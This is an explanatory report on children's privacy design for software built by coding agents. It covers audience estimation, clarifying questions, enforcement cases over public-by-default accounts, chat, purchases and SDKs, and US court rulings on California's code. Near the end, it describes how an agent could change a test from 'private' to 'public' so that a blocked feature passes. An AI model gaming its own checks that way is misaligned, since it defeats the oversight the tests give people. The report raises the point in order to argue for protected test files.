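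Analytics can help if the agent works from usage totals that the client already holds. The law firm Macfarlanes, summarising the ICO's draft guidance on the subject, lists evidence of user behaviour from which a company could infer an age range. For example, use might rise at four o'clock on school days and spread across the whole day in the holidays. Collecting every user's birth date would be a poor way to settle the question, because it would add sensitive data to a product that may already hold too much.

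An agent can look up similar products before it writes any code, and the ICO suggests using them as evidence. If the app is new and the client has no research budget, published figures about the app's closest rivals may be the only audience data available.

### An illustrative estimate for the habit tracker

Take the habit tracker with the cartoon pet again, and add streaks, a friends list and a leaderboard. A streak is a count of consecutive days on which the user has kept a habit. The client now calls the app "for everyone". **All the numbers in this example are illustrative assumptions.**

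The agent starts by assuming that 10% of comparable apps attract many children, which gives odds of 1 to 9. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each feature it finds. The ratio is the share of apps with many child users that have the feature, divided by the share of other apps that have it.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
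| Cartoon pet | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Streaks and leaderboard | 3 | 18 to 9 | 67% |

The 67% result is too high because the calculation treats the clues as independent. Designers who choose a cartoon pet often add streaks and rankings to give the pet something to react to, whatever the users' age. Once the agent knows about the pet, the streaks are therefore weaker evidence that the users are children.

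The correct ratio for the second clue compares only apps that already have the first. If A is the cartoon pet and B is the streaks and leaderboard, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × [P(A | children) ÷ P(A | no children)] × [P(B | A, children) ÷ P(B | A, no children)]

Here "children" means that many children use the app, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose streaks and leaderboards appear in 60% of apps with many child users and 20% of other apps, which gives the ratio of 3. Cartoon characters might appear in 75% of apps with many child users and 50% of other apps, which gives a ratio of only 1.5. The odds that many children use the app are then 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%.

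The calculation leaves out the friends list because adults like friends lists too. The list still matters because strangers may be able to contact any children who join. The phrase "for everyone" has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the estimate.

The estimate also depends on what "many children" means. The UK and Vermont thresholds are so low that a free app with a broad audience could meet them without any childlike features, so 10% would be far too low a starting estimate for those tests. COPPA's test, which depends on whether the product targets children, needs a separate estimate, and for this app it would probably be lower.

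### What automated classifiers achieve

The ratios of 6 and 3 are guesses. Measured ratios are rare, but one can be calculated from the work of Moti and colleagues.

Researchers first tried to find children's websites using existing category labels. VirusTotal, a service that combines labels from several security companies, put 1,264 of the million most popular websites in a category related to children, but the researchers found that 68.6% of these were false positives. They then trained a language model to classify websites using only a page's title and description. They trained it on 576 child-directed sites and about 2,500 others.

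In testing, 86% of the sites the classifier flagged were child-directed (its precision), and it flagged 70% of the child-directed sites (its recall). On average, each round of testing included about 58 child-directed sites, of which it flagged 40, and about 250 other sites, of which it wrongly flagged 6. It was therefore roughly 29 times as likely to flag a child-directed site as any other site (its likelihood ratio), which makes a flag far stronger evidence of a child audience than a cartoon pet is.

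Even so, the reliability of a positive result depends on the starting probability that a site is child-directed. A positive result would raise a probability of 10% to about 76%, but 1% to only about 23%. Child-directed sites are much rarer on the open web than they were in the test data, which probably helps to explain why only 64% of the classifier's top 2,500 results were actually child-directed. Four of the results were adult entertainment sites, probably because their very short descriptions contained words such as "teens" and "cartoon".

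People find the task hard too. Two of the researchers labelled the same 50 sites and disagreed about five. In the full check, they could not decide on an audience for 5.5% of the sites. A better model cannot remove errors that come from an unclear category.

Newer language models need no special training for this kind of work. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2025) report strong results from using general-purpose models to identify government websites and to determine a site's country and category. They also used the models to pick out adult sites from a list of popular ones. An agent could similarly ask such a model whether children are likely to use a product, though the model's accuracy on that question would need separate testing.

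Predicting content ratings has proved harder. A 2025 system by Denipitiyage and colleagues used the icon, screenshots and description of Android games to choose among five Australian age ratings, and was right 53.1% of the time. The researchers checked 350 games for which it had predicted a rating at least two classes above the developer's. They found a likely violation in 62 (17.7%), so more than four in five of these warnings were false. Of those 62 games, 14 later disappeared from the store and another 20 received a higher rating.

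QwenSafe, the model that Denipitiyage and colleagues built in 2026, looks for the 12 kinds of sensitive content that Apple asked developers to declare. The researchers trained it on 2,340 iPhone apps and tested it on 981 others. On average it found 51% of the content that developers had declared, against 50% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. QwenSafe's rate ranged from 74% for contests to 25% for real gambling. It also flagged undeclared content in 9.37% of the test apps, though some of these flags are probably false alarms, given its error rates.

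These systems predate the strongest current models, which would probably score higher. A bigger limitation is that Moti and colleagues' classifier detects sites aimed at children and the rating systems detect content unsuitable for them, so neither kind would pick out an ordinary photo app with a six-year-old user. A positive result is a useful clue about whether COPPA applies, but a negative one does little to rule out the UK code.

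### How likely is likely enough?

An agent that estimates a 50% chance that children will use a product still has to decide what to build. It might add protections for children who never use the product, which inconveniences adults and may cost the client money, or it might leave out protections that children turn out to need.

Let *p* be the probability that many children will use the product, *C* the cost of needless protection and *H* the harm of missing protection. If the agent adds the protection, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the agent leaves it out, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Adding it is better when:

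*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

***p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)**

Each protection has its own threshold because *C* and *H* differ between protections, so the agent never has to decide whether the habit tracker is "a children's app". The values of *C* and *H* in this table are again illustrative, and only their ratio matters.

| Protection | *C* | *H* | Threshold | At 50% | At 67% |
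|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep profiles and leaderboard names private by default | 1 | 19 | 5% | Add | Add |
| Leave out behavioural advertising | 1 | 4 | 20% | Add | Add |
| Require a parent's consent from every user | 3 | 2 | 60% | Leave out | Add |

Adults can change a private profile with one tap, so making profiles private by default is worthwhile even if child users are unlikely. Requiring parental consent for every user would ruin an app for office workers, so the agent needs much stronger evidence of child users before doing that. If the agent had treated the pet and the streaks as independent clues instead of correcting for their overlap, it would have estimated a 67% chance of child users and required parental consent for everyone.

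The formula holds only if the protection prevents all of the harm. If it prevents a fraction *r*, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ (*C* + *rH*). With *C* = 1 and *H* = 4, the threshold is 20% if the protection always works and 33% if half of the children get around it.

*H* should include the harm to children as well as the client's possible fines. Regulators are unlikely to notice an app with 300 users, so an agent that counted only fines would conclude that small apps hardly need protection, even if a stranger could message a 9-year-old through one of them. The agent also cannot use the formula to override the law. If a product is directed to children under 13, COPPA requires parental consent regardless of the formula's result.

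### Requirements that clients leave out

None of this helps if the agent never thinks about children. Several recent experiments have tested how well agents handle unstated requirements, although none concerns child design duties.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounded simple but carried an unstated condition that the agent could discover by exploring the phone. In one task, a user wanted to share a pair of wireless earbuds with a colleague to listen to a podcast. The agent had to notice that the sound was in stereo and off balance, so each person would have heard only part of it.

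The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of the tasks. On the 46 privacy and security tasks it scored 47.8%, and several other models scored below 20%. In 156 partly failed attempts where the agent could have found the missing information, a common cause of failure was acting on what it saw first without investigating further.

The 48.3% figure understates how often agents succeed at everyday requests, because the researchers discarded every task that all the models passed and did not let agents ask the user questions. The models are also about a year old. This kind of failure still matters for coding agents, which can easily build a leaderboard without opening the client's folder of cartoon artwork.

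More recent results on programming tasks follow the same pattern. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents with six models on 163 changes to existing software. The agents completed 31.5% of the tasks on average. The most common main cause of failure, in 24.5% to 46.0% of attempts, was that the agent had not worked out a requirement implicit in the request.

Asking the client makes a large difference. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models attempted 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, producing working software for 67% of the tasks.

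The researchers also varied how much two of the models knew:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed half to two-thirds of the gap between knowing almost nothing and knowing everything. The original Upwork conversations also suggest that questions work best early. In conversations where clients revealed requirements after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter.

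SWE-Clar is still a favourable setting for questions, because an agent could get the complete requirements by asking its simulated client. A real client who has never heard of the Children's Code can't provide complete requirements, and may not know who will use the app. An agent can ask that client for facts, but it has to supply the legal requirement itself.

### Which questions to ask

By default, models tend to ask too few questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on small programming problems with missing details. When simply told to ask if necessary, the models asked only 19% of the important questions. Another method produced questions more freely and covered 28% of the important ones, but five out of six of its questions were unnecessary.

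CONTRA chooses questions by their consequences. It works as follows:

1. The model lists many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two groups consistently produce different results.
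5. It asks up to five of the surviving questions, and after each answer it reconsiders whether the rest are still needed.

This raised the share of important questions found to 38%, and 45% of the questions asked were useful. On a combined score for both qualities, CONTRA reached 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. It still missed most of the important questions, so giving an agent a standing instruction to check for child users would be safer than relying on a general method to ask about them.

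The principle behind CONTRA transfers well. Before asking whether children will use the habit tracker, the agent can compare the app it would build if they will with the one it would build if they won't. If profiles will be private in both versions, the agent can make them private without asking. If only one version needs parental consent, the question is worth asking the client. The agent would have to compare more than what appears on screen, because two apps can look identical while one sends device identifiers to an advertising company.

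In terms of the threshold, the agent should ask when a plausible answer could move its estimate across the line for something it is about to build. It should also ask about facts that the client knows. "Is your app directed to children?" is a legal question, and most clients can only guess at the answer. These are easier:

| Question | What the answer helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Where will you advertise the app, and who will appear in the advertisements? | Whether it targets children |
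| Which existing apps is it most like? | Whose audience figures the agent should look up |
| Do you expect schools, clubs or families to use it? | Whether children will arrive through an adult |
| Can anyone sign up, or only people you invite? | Whether children can get in at all |
| If it is already live, has a parent or child ever contacted you? | Whether the client already knows of child users |

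For the habit tracker, the questions about advertising and similar apps would probably change the estimate the most. An answer such as "we'll promote it to parents as a bedtime routine" would raise it well above 60%. If the client plans to sell the app only through employers, the estimate would drop sharply.

### When the client says "no children"

A client may respond that no children will use the product. The client may be right, and usually knows the business better than the agent does. But clients often mean only that the product isn't aimed at children, who may use it anyway. Some clients will also say no children will use it to avoid extra work, and the YouTube case shows that a company can make this claim while saying the opposite in its sales pitches.

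The agent can treat a client's statement that no children will use the app like any other clue. Suppose that 80% of clients whose apps attract few children would say this, and so would 40% of clients whose apps attract many. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the probability that the habit tracker attracts many children falls from 50% to 33%. That is still above the illustrative thresholds for making profiles private and leaving out behavioural advertising, so neither decision changes.

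A client's statement about who will use the product is much stronger evidence if the agent can enforce it in the product. If the client says that only employees of one company will use the tracker, the agent can restrict sign-up to accounts that the company issues. With a likelihood ratio of 1 to 50 for that restriction, the probability falls from 50% to about 2%, below every threshold in the table. The agent should record the restriction as the reason for its conclusion, because the estimate no longer holds if the client later opens sign-up to the public.

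## Which design choices have regulators penalised, and what should be built instead?

Once an agent suspects that children will use a product, it has to decide what to build differently. Enforcement cases help because they apply broad standards to particular settings. Many of the faults in these cases were defaults that a developer could have changed with very little code.

| Design choice | Case | Result |
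|---|---|---|
| Accounts public by default | Instagram, 2022 | €405 million fine |
| Accounts public by default | TikTok, 2023 | €345 million fine |
| Voice and text chat on by default | Epic Games, 2022 | Order to turn chat off by default, alongside a $275 million COPPA penalty |
| Purchases from a single button press | Epic Games, 2022 | $245 million in refunds |
| Misconfigured SDKs | Tilting Point, 2024 | $500,000 penalty |
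| An SDK that collected children's location | Apitor, 2025 | $500,000 penalty, suspended |
| Videos without the label that turns off targeted advertising | Disney, 2025 | $10 million penalty |
| Children able to bypass a restricted mode | TikTok, 2026 | $400 million settlement, now in doubt |

The amounts can't be used to rank the faults by seriousness, because some cases combined several faults and a penalty also depends on what the company can pay. The American cases are again settlements. Apitor neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that TikTok settled without admitting wrongdoing. Regulators also choose whom to pursue, so a feature may be unlawful even if it appears in no case.

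### Accounts that start public

Article 25(2) of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires companies to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the user acts to allow it. The UK GDPR has the same rule. The rule protects users of every age, so an agent can make the habit tracker's profiles private without first settling whether the app is for children.

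Ireland's regulator leads many European cases against American technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning the processing of personal data relating to child users* describes two faults in Instagram. The sign-up system made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default. Instagram also let these users open business accounts, which at certain times showed their phone number or email address publicly.

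The regulator fined Instagram's owner, Meta, €405 million in September 2022. It found breaches of eight GDPR provisions, including the duties to minimise data and to carry out an impact assessment. Meta disagreed with how the regulator calculated the fine.

TikTok's fine of €345 million followed a year later and covered its conduct in the last five months of 2020. Children's profiles were public by default, so anyone could view what they posted, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Watchdog hands TikTok fine of €345 million* (2023). The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) also found that TikTok had breached the principle of fairness by using dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. It added that finding to its draft decision after Berlin's regulator asked for it and the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes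 between national regulators, agreed.

One screen in that dispute invited new users to make their account private or press "Skip", which left the account public. Another showed "Post Now" in bolder text than "Cancel" when a child was about to publish a video. A private default is not enough if the next screen pushes the child to change it. "Skip" should always leave the more private option in place, and the two choices on each screen should be equally prominent.

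An agent should set the private default in the database as well as on the sign-up form, because users who arrive through a school import or another platform's sign-in button can bypass the form. Public pages should leave out email addresses and phone numbers. If strangers need to contact a business account, a contact form can pass on messages without showing the address.

### Chat that starts switched on

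Epic Games runs Fortnite, an online game that had more than 400 million users when the FTC brought its case in 2022. The game matched children and teenagers with strangers and turned on live voice and text chat by default. The FTC alleged that users were bullied, threatened and harassed as a result. Epic's employees had asked the company as early as 2017 to make voice chat opt-in. Epic eventually added an off switch, but the FTC said it was hard to find.

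The $275 million penalty was for COPPA violations, mainly collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. COPPA does not protect teenagers, so the FTC challenged the chat default under its general power to act against unfair business practices. That power is not limited to child-directed products, so a client whose app falls outside COPPA could still face a similar case.

Under the order, Epic must keep voice and text chat off for children and teenagers until someone turns it on through a privacy setting. A parent must do this for a child under 13, but teenagers can do it themselves.

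Epic introduced "cabined accounts" shortly before the settlement, according to Engadget's *Epic Games will pay $520 million to settle FTC's 'Fortnite' case*. These let young players keep playing while features such as voice chat stay locked until a parent agrees. This is a better model for an agent than blocking the whole app, because a child who is locked out has a strong reason to lie about their age.

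For the habit tracker, the agent could leave out free text and let friends choose from a dozen fixed messages, such as "Well done!" Children could still encourage each other, but they couldn't type their address or school. If the client later wants open chat, the agent can add it as a separate feature that is off by default.

### Purchases from one button press

The FTC's second case against Epic concerned payments by players of all ages. Fortnite's button layout was inconsistent, and a single press could trigger a charge. Players could be charged when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode, while a loading screen was showing, or when they pressed the button next to the one for previewing an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency without any action by the cardholder.

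According to the complaint, Epic ignored more than a million user complaints and used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. It also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The order bars it from charging anyone without affirmative consent and from locking people out for disputing unauthorised charges.

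A safer purchase takes two actions. The first opens a screen showing the item and its price in real money, and the second confirms the purchase. The confirm button should not appear where the player was tapping, since a young child may tap the same spot several times. On a child's account, the cardholder should approve each purchase with a password or through the app store's approval system.

A 2025 settlement bars the operator of Genshin Impact from selling randomised prizes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. The simplest alternative is to sell the item itself at a stated price.

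### SDKs that nobody configured

In June 2024, California and the city of Los Angeles reached a $500,000 settlement with Tilting Point, a mobile games publisher, over a cooking game based on the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. According to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Attorney General Bonta, L.A. City Attorney Feldstein Soto, Announce $500,000 Settlement* (2024), the company had "inadvertently misconfigured" its SDKs, which then collected and sold children's data without parental consent.

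The game asked players their age, but the screen started at a birth year of 1953, according to Perkins Coie's *California Attorney General Announces Children’s Privacy Settlement with Mobile Game*. A child who pressed "continue" without changing the year was treated as an adult. According to *New CCPA Enforcement Action*, the complaint alleged that the SDKs shared data even about players who had said they were under 16 and had reached the child version of the game.

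An SDK's documentation and default settings can make a mistake more likely, but California still held Tilting Point responsible for the configuration. A coding agent could make such a mistake by copying the provider's quick-start example, which may be fine in an app for adults. The settlement requires Tilting Point to review the SDKs in its apps and their configuration, and to report on its compliance every year.

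An agent can avoid most of this by leaving out advertising and analytics SDKs. A small app can count visits on its own server without identifying anyone. If the client needs an SDK, the order in which the app runs its code matters:

1. The app opens without starting the SDK.
2. It establishes whether to apply the child settings. In an app whose primary audience is children, the answer is always yes.
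3. It sets the SDK's child-directed flag to true and turns off advertising identifiers.
4. Only then does it start the SDK, if the provider permits use in children's products at all.

If the third and fourth steps are in the wrong order, the SDK may send a device identifier before it receives the flag. The settings page would still look correct, so the agent has to inspect network traffic to find the fault.

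### Location

Apitor, a Chinese company, sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, who program them through a free app. The FTC alleged that Android users had to turn on location sharing to use the app and connect the toy. The app contained a third-party SDK called JPush, which sent the child's precise location to servers run by JPush's developer. The developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor nevertheless claimed in its privacy policies that it complied with COPPA.

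The September 2025 settlement set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay. Apitor must ensure that any third-party software it uses complies with COPPA. It must also delete the data it collected unlawfully, unless it notifies parents and they consent to its keeping the data.

A coding agent could make a similar mistake even when the app doesn't need the user's location. Before version 12, Android generally required apps to have location permission to search for nearby Bluetooth devices, so older example code for connected toys often requests it. Newer versions have a separate Bluetooth permission, and the developer can declare that the app won't use it to work out the user's location. The distinction matters because once a user grants an app location permission, the SDKs inside it can generally use that permission too.

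Most apps don't need the user's location. If a feature does, such as a map of nearby playgrounds, the app can ask for a town or use an approximate position once. The rest of the app should keep working if the user refuses. If a child agrees, the app should still switch location off at the end of the session, as the UK code requires.

### Profiling and targeted advertising

Profiling means using data about a person to predict things such as their interests or behaviour. Under the UK code, it should normally be off by default. A single "I agree" button for everything is inadequate under the amended COPPA Rule. A parent's consent to data collection does not automatically cover targeted advertising, and the operator needs separate consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

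California's privacy law extends part of this protection to older children. Before selling or sharing a child's data, a business must get a parent's consent if the child is under 13, or the child's own consent if the child is 13 to 15. Venable's *California Attorney General's Recent Enforcement of CCPA and COPPA* (2024) points out that the Tilting Point case was brought under both this law and COPPA, so similar conduct led to claims about two age groups.

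Disney's case over missing "made for kids" labels on YouTube shows how one setting can control advertising across a whole catalogue. A federal judge approved the $10 million settlement in December 2025, according to the FTC. The Justice Department says Disney must also create a programme to ensure its YouTube videos comply with COPPA.

The usual alternative is contextual advertising, which depends on what is on the screen rather than who is looking at it. A spelling game, for example, can show every player an advertisement for a dictionary. The advertising provider still must not use identifiers to build profiles. The game can also recommend the next level to everyone, or let children choose a topic, without recording what holds their attention longest.

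Each video or game in a catalogue should have its own audience label rather than inherit one from its channel or folder. An unlabelled item should get the child settings until someone reviews it.

### Data kept too long

Under COPPA, operators may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. The amended Rule also requires a written retention policy with a time limit for deletion. In its complaint against Epic, the FTC alleged that the company made parents who asked for deletion go through unreasonable steps, and sometimes failed to delete the data.

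The largest case of 2026 shows how long a deletion duty can last. In 2019, the FTC's settlement with Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor, required the company to take down videos made by children under 13 and to either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent to keep it. The Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024, alleging among other things that it let children under 13 bypass "Kids Mode", which would have restricted data collection, according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026).

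In August 2026, TikTok agreed to a settlement under which it would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 order (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). That additional $100 million was more than 17 times the original penalty of $5.7 million.

Judge George Wu said on 21 September that he would not end the order merely because the government asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. What happened to the rest of the deal is less clear. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the whole settlement, while Shepardson's *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026) described his tentative ruling three days earlier as rejecting only one part.

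Deletion is much easier to build into an app at the start than to add later. Each kind of data needs a retention period and a job that enforces it. The habit tracker might delete accounts after 12 months without use and support messages after 90 days. These periods are examples, since neither COPPA nor the UK GDPR gives a number. Deletion also has to cover uploaded photos, logs and any copy that an SDK provider holds. Backups need their own expiry date, or a child's deleted data will reappear when somebody restores one.

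### Notifications and streaks

None of the penalties in the table was for notifications or streaks, so the duty here comes mainly from the UK code's standard on detrimental use. Its guidance discusses reward loops and notifications as ways of keeping users online, and recommends pause buttons that let children take a break without losing progress.

An ordinary streak resets to zero after a missed day, so a child who has logged a habit for 60 days loses the whole count by missing one. The habit tracker could pause the count on missed days or show the total number of days completed, which never falls. An adult who likes the pressure of a strict streak could turn it on.

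Notifications should be off by default, and the app should ask neutrally for permission to send them. *Playful but Persuasive* (Krahl, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's app that asked for this permission with the words "Don't leave your friends hungry!" Other apps sent messages such as "I want to cuddle!" The agent could easily write similar messages for the habit tracker's pet. A message such as "Your reading reminder is due" reminds the child without making them feel responsible for a cartoon's feelings. The agent can also set quiet hours overnight.

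### AI chat features

Suppose the client now wants the pet to talk, using a language model. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that can talk only about the game. A pet that asks about the user's day and remembers the answer a week later would probably fall under the law.

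The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it has further duties:

- It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI.
- During a continuing conversation, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
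- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A child who talks to the habit tracker's pet for 20 minutes a day would never reach the three-hour limit and see the reminder, so the agent could show it at the start of every conversation.

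In September 2025 the FTC also began studying how chatbots affect the mental health of children and teenagers, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The study imposes no design standard. The agency used its power to demand information from companies, which doesn't involve accusing them of breaking the law.

Privacy duties also apply to chats. Addae and colleagues warn that friendly chatbots can encourage children to reveal too much. They also explain that personal data can remain in caches, in embeddings (lists of numbers used to search text by meaning) and in a model's parameters. Deleting the visible conversation is therefore not enough. An agent should keep transcripts for the shortest workable time, store no long-term memories of a child by default, and choose a model provider that does not train on the conversations.

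For many products, the safest option is to avoid using a language model. A virtual pet with 200 prewritten lines can congratulate a child on brushing their teeth, and it can't ask where the child lives. If the client insists on open conversation, that feature should be off by default and tested separately.

Those tests need repeating because a model can answer the same message differently each time. The agent could, for example, send messages about self-harm and check that every reply refers the user to help. If the failure rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would all pass only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A clean result from 300 runs is therefore good evidence that the failure rate on those test messages is below 1%, but children will write things that the test messages don't cover.

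### How common these faults are

We can learn little about ordinary products from penalties, because regulators investigate so few of them. Krahl and colleagues looked at 20 free children's games in German-speaking countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Each had at least 50 million downloads, an age rating of 4+ and Google's "Teacher Approved" badge. Two researchers played each game for an hour, tapping bright objects and accepting offers as a four-year-old might.

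All 20 games contained deceptive design. The researchers found 116 instances, with a median of 5.5 different patterns per game and a maximum of 14. Eighteen games used some form of "sneaking", such as a gift icon that opened an advertisement. Thirteen used emotional or sensory manipulation, including sad animated pets.

The researchers also counted 500 advertisements in 40 hours of play, and players could not skip 359 of them immediately. One pet game showed 108 in two hours, almost one a minute. An advertisement for a "nude scanner" app contained explicit images.

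The sample is small, adults imitated the children, and the researchers did not decide whether each pattern was illegal. The results still show that a store's approval badge is weak evidence of good design. Some games added advertising only after the player had invested time, so a test that covers just the first few minutes would miss it. An agent could easily test for other faults, such as the parental checks in some games that allowed unlimited guesses and the several privacy controls that did nothing.

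Data flows are harder to see from the screen. *DIFFAUDIT* (Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared the network traffic of child, adolescent and adult accounts on Duolingo, Minecraft, Quizlet, Roblox, TikTok and YouTube, including YouTube Kids. It recorded more than 440,000 outgoing requests before login, during sign-up and during use, then sorted them by data type and destination.

All six services handled the data of younger users and adults similarly. They collected identifiers and personal information before login, when they could not yet know the user's age, and all but one shared such data with advertising or tracking companies at that stage.

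These results date from 2023 and may no longer describe the same products. The researchers' legal standard is also stricter than the FTC's in one respect, because they treat general-audience services as directed to children, whereas the FTC separates general-audience products from mixed-audience ones. Similar data flows could also be harmless if a service protected adults as well as it protected children. The data sharing before login is harder to excuse, and an agent can use the researchers' method to check any app for it.

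### Has the UK code changed products?

Some large products have become more private since the UK code appeared, but the cause is hard to isolate. According to Reed Smith, Meta said by September 2022 that new Instagram users under 18 automatically received private accounts. The UK code may have prompted this change, since companies had to conform to it from September 2021. But Ireland had opened its Instagram inquiry in September 2020, so Meta had at least two reasons to change the default.

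The British penalties of 2026 suggest that the code's effect was uneven. SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children’s privacy failures* (2026) reports that Reddit, like Imgur's owner, had failed to carry out an impact assessment. Reddit's failure continued for more than three years after the code's deadline.

Comparing the same products in Britain and elsewhere, before and after September 2021, would give better evidence. If a default changed only for British children, the code would be the most likely explanation. A worldwide change would be harder to attribute to the code, even if the code had prompted it.

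### Turning the defaults into tests

Later edits can undo an app's good defaults. A client might ask for "more social features" six months after launch, and the agent may make profiles public without knowing why they were private. An automated test can catch the change before release. The values below are a conservative starting point for a product that children are likely to use, and the time periods are illustrative.

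| Feature | Starting value | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Private | Create an account by every available route and request its profile as a stranger. Fail if any personal data comes back |
| Contact details | Absent from public pages | Give a test user a distinctive email address and phone number. Fail if either appears in a public response |
| Chat | Off | Send a message to a new account. Fail if it arrives |
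| Purchases | Two actions, plus cardholder approval for a child | Press each button once on every screen, including loading screens. Fail if a charge occurs |
| SDKs | None, or child flag on before start-up | Record traffic from first launch onwards. Fail if data goes to a destination outside an approved list |
| Location | No permission requested | Inspect the finished app's permissions. Fail if location is among them |
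| Personalised advertising | Off | Inspect advertising requests from two child accounts with different histories. Fail if either contains an identifier or a user's interests |
| Retention | Delete after 12 months without use | Move the test clock forward 366 days and run the deletion job. Fail if personal data remains |
| Notifications | Off | Leave a new account unused for a week. Fail if the app sends a reminder |
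| Streak | Pauses on missed days | Skip a day. Fail if the count falls |
| AI chat | Off, with no long-term memory | Open a new account. Fail if the chat responds before someone enables it |

The first test might look like this in the programming language Python:

```python
def test_new_profile_is_private():
    child = create_test_account()
    assert child.profile_visibility == "private"

    response = view_profile(child, viewer=stranger)
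    assert response.personal_data is None
```

The first `assert` line checks the stored setting, and the second checks what a stranger receives. Both are necessary because a profile can be labelled "private" while faulty database rules still let anyone read it. This kind of weakness exposed data on sites built with Lovable.

An agent that can edit the app can usually edit its tests too. If a test blocks the client's new feature, the quickest fix is to change "private" to "public" in both the app and the test. The tests should therefore be in a protected file that the agent cannot change without a person's approval, and each test should have a short note explaining which duty it enforces.

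## Which child design duties have survived in American courts?

A note explaining which duty a test enforces goes out of date if a court blocks that duty. Courts have repeatedly blocked duties in California, which enacted the first American children's design code in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the code took effect.

High-privacy defaults and limits on location tracking have survived so far. The courts have blocked the impact assessment, most limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns. A new California law, written with those rulings in mind, will replace the whole code on 1 January 2027. Neither the rulings nor the new law affects COPPA.

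### Two constitutional objections

The first objection is that a duty regulates speech by its content. Under the First Amendment, courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. They uphold such a law only if the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. An easier test applies to laws that affect speech regardless of content, and neither test applies to laws that don't affect expression.

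For example, a rule that children's profiles in the habit tracker must be private by default applies whatever the profiles contain, while a rule against showing children upsetting articles about dieting depends on what the articles say.

The second objection is that a duty is too vague to obey. A law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it forbids, and it must not invite arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply these requirements more strictly when speech is involved, because a company that is unsure of the rule may remove lawful material to be safe. A duty such as "start with location off" is much easier to follow than "do not harm a child's well-being."

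Legislators can fix a vague law by choosing clearer words, but the first objection would remain because the law would still regulate content.

### The Moody test

A company can challenge a law as applied, by arguing that the state cannot enforce it against that company. It can also bring a facial challenge, by arguing that the law is invalid in all or most of its applications. NetChoice has relied mainly on facial challenges, which protect far more companies if they succeed.

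The Supreme Court made these harder to win in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. A court must now take two steps:

1. It works out everything the law covers, meaning which activities by which companies.
2. It decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and compares them with the rest.

The challenge succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Suppose a privacy law covers 100 kinds of online service and restricts speech on 10 of them. A challenger can't win by proving its case about those 10 and ignoring the other 90. The Supreme Court did not say what percentage would be enough, but the challenger has to produce evidence about the law's full range of applications. The Ninth Circuit, California's federal appeals court,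 has accepted that this may be "daunting, if not impossible".

A challenger does not need to catalogue a duty's applications if the duty raises the same constitutional issue in every one. The California rulings depend heavily on which duties fit that description.

The test can also keep a doubtful law in court for years. Masnick reports in *moody*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that the judge in the Florida case refused in June 2026 to decide it for either side without a trial. The same judge had first blocked the law five years earlier.

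### California's code, 2023 to 2025

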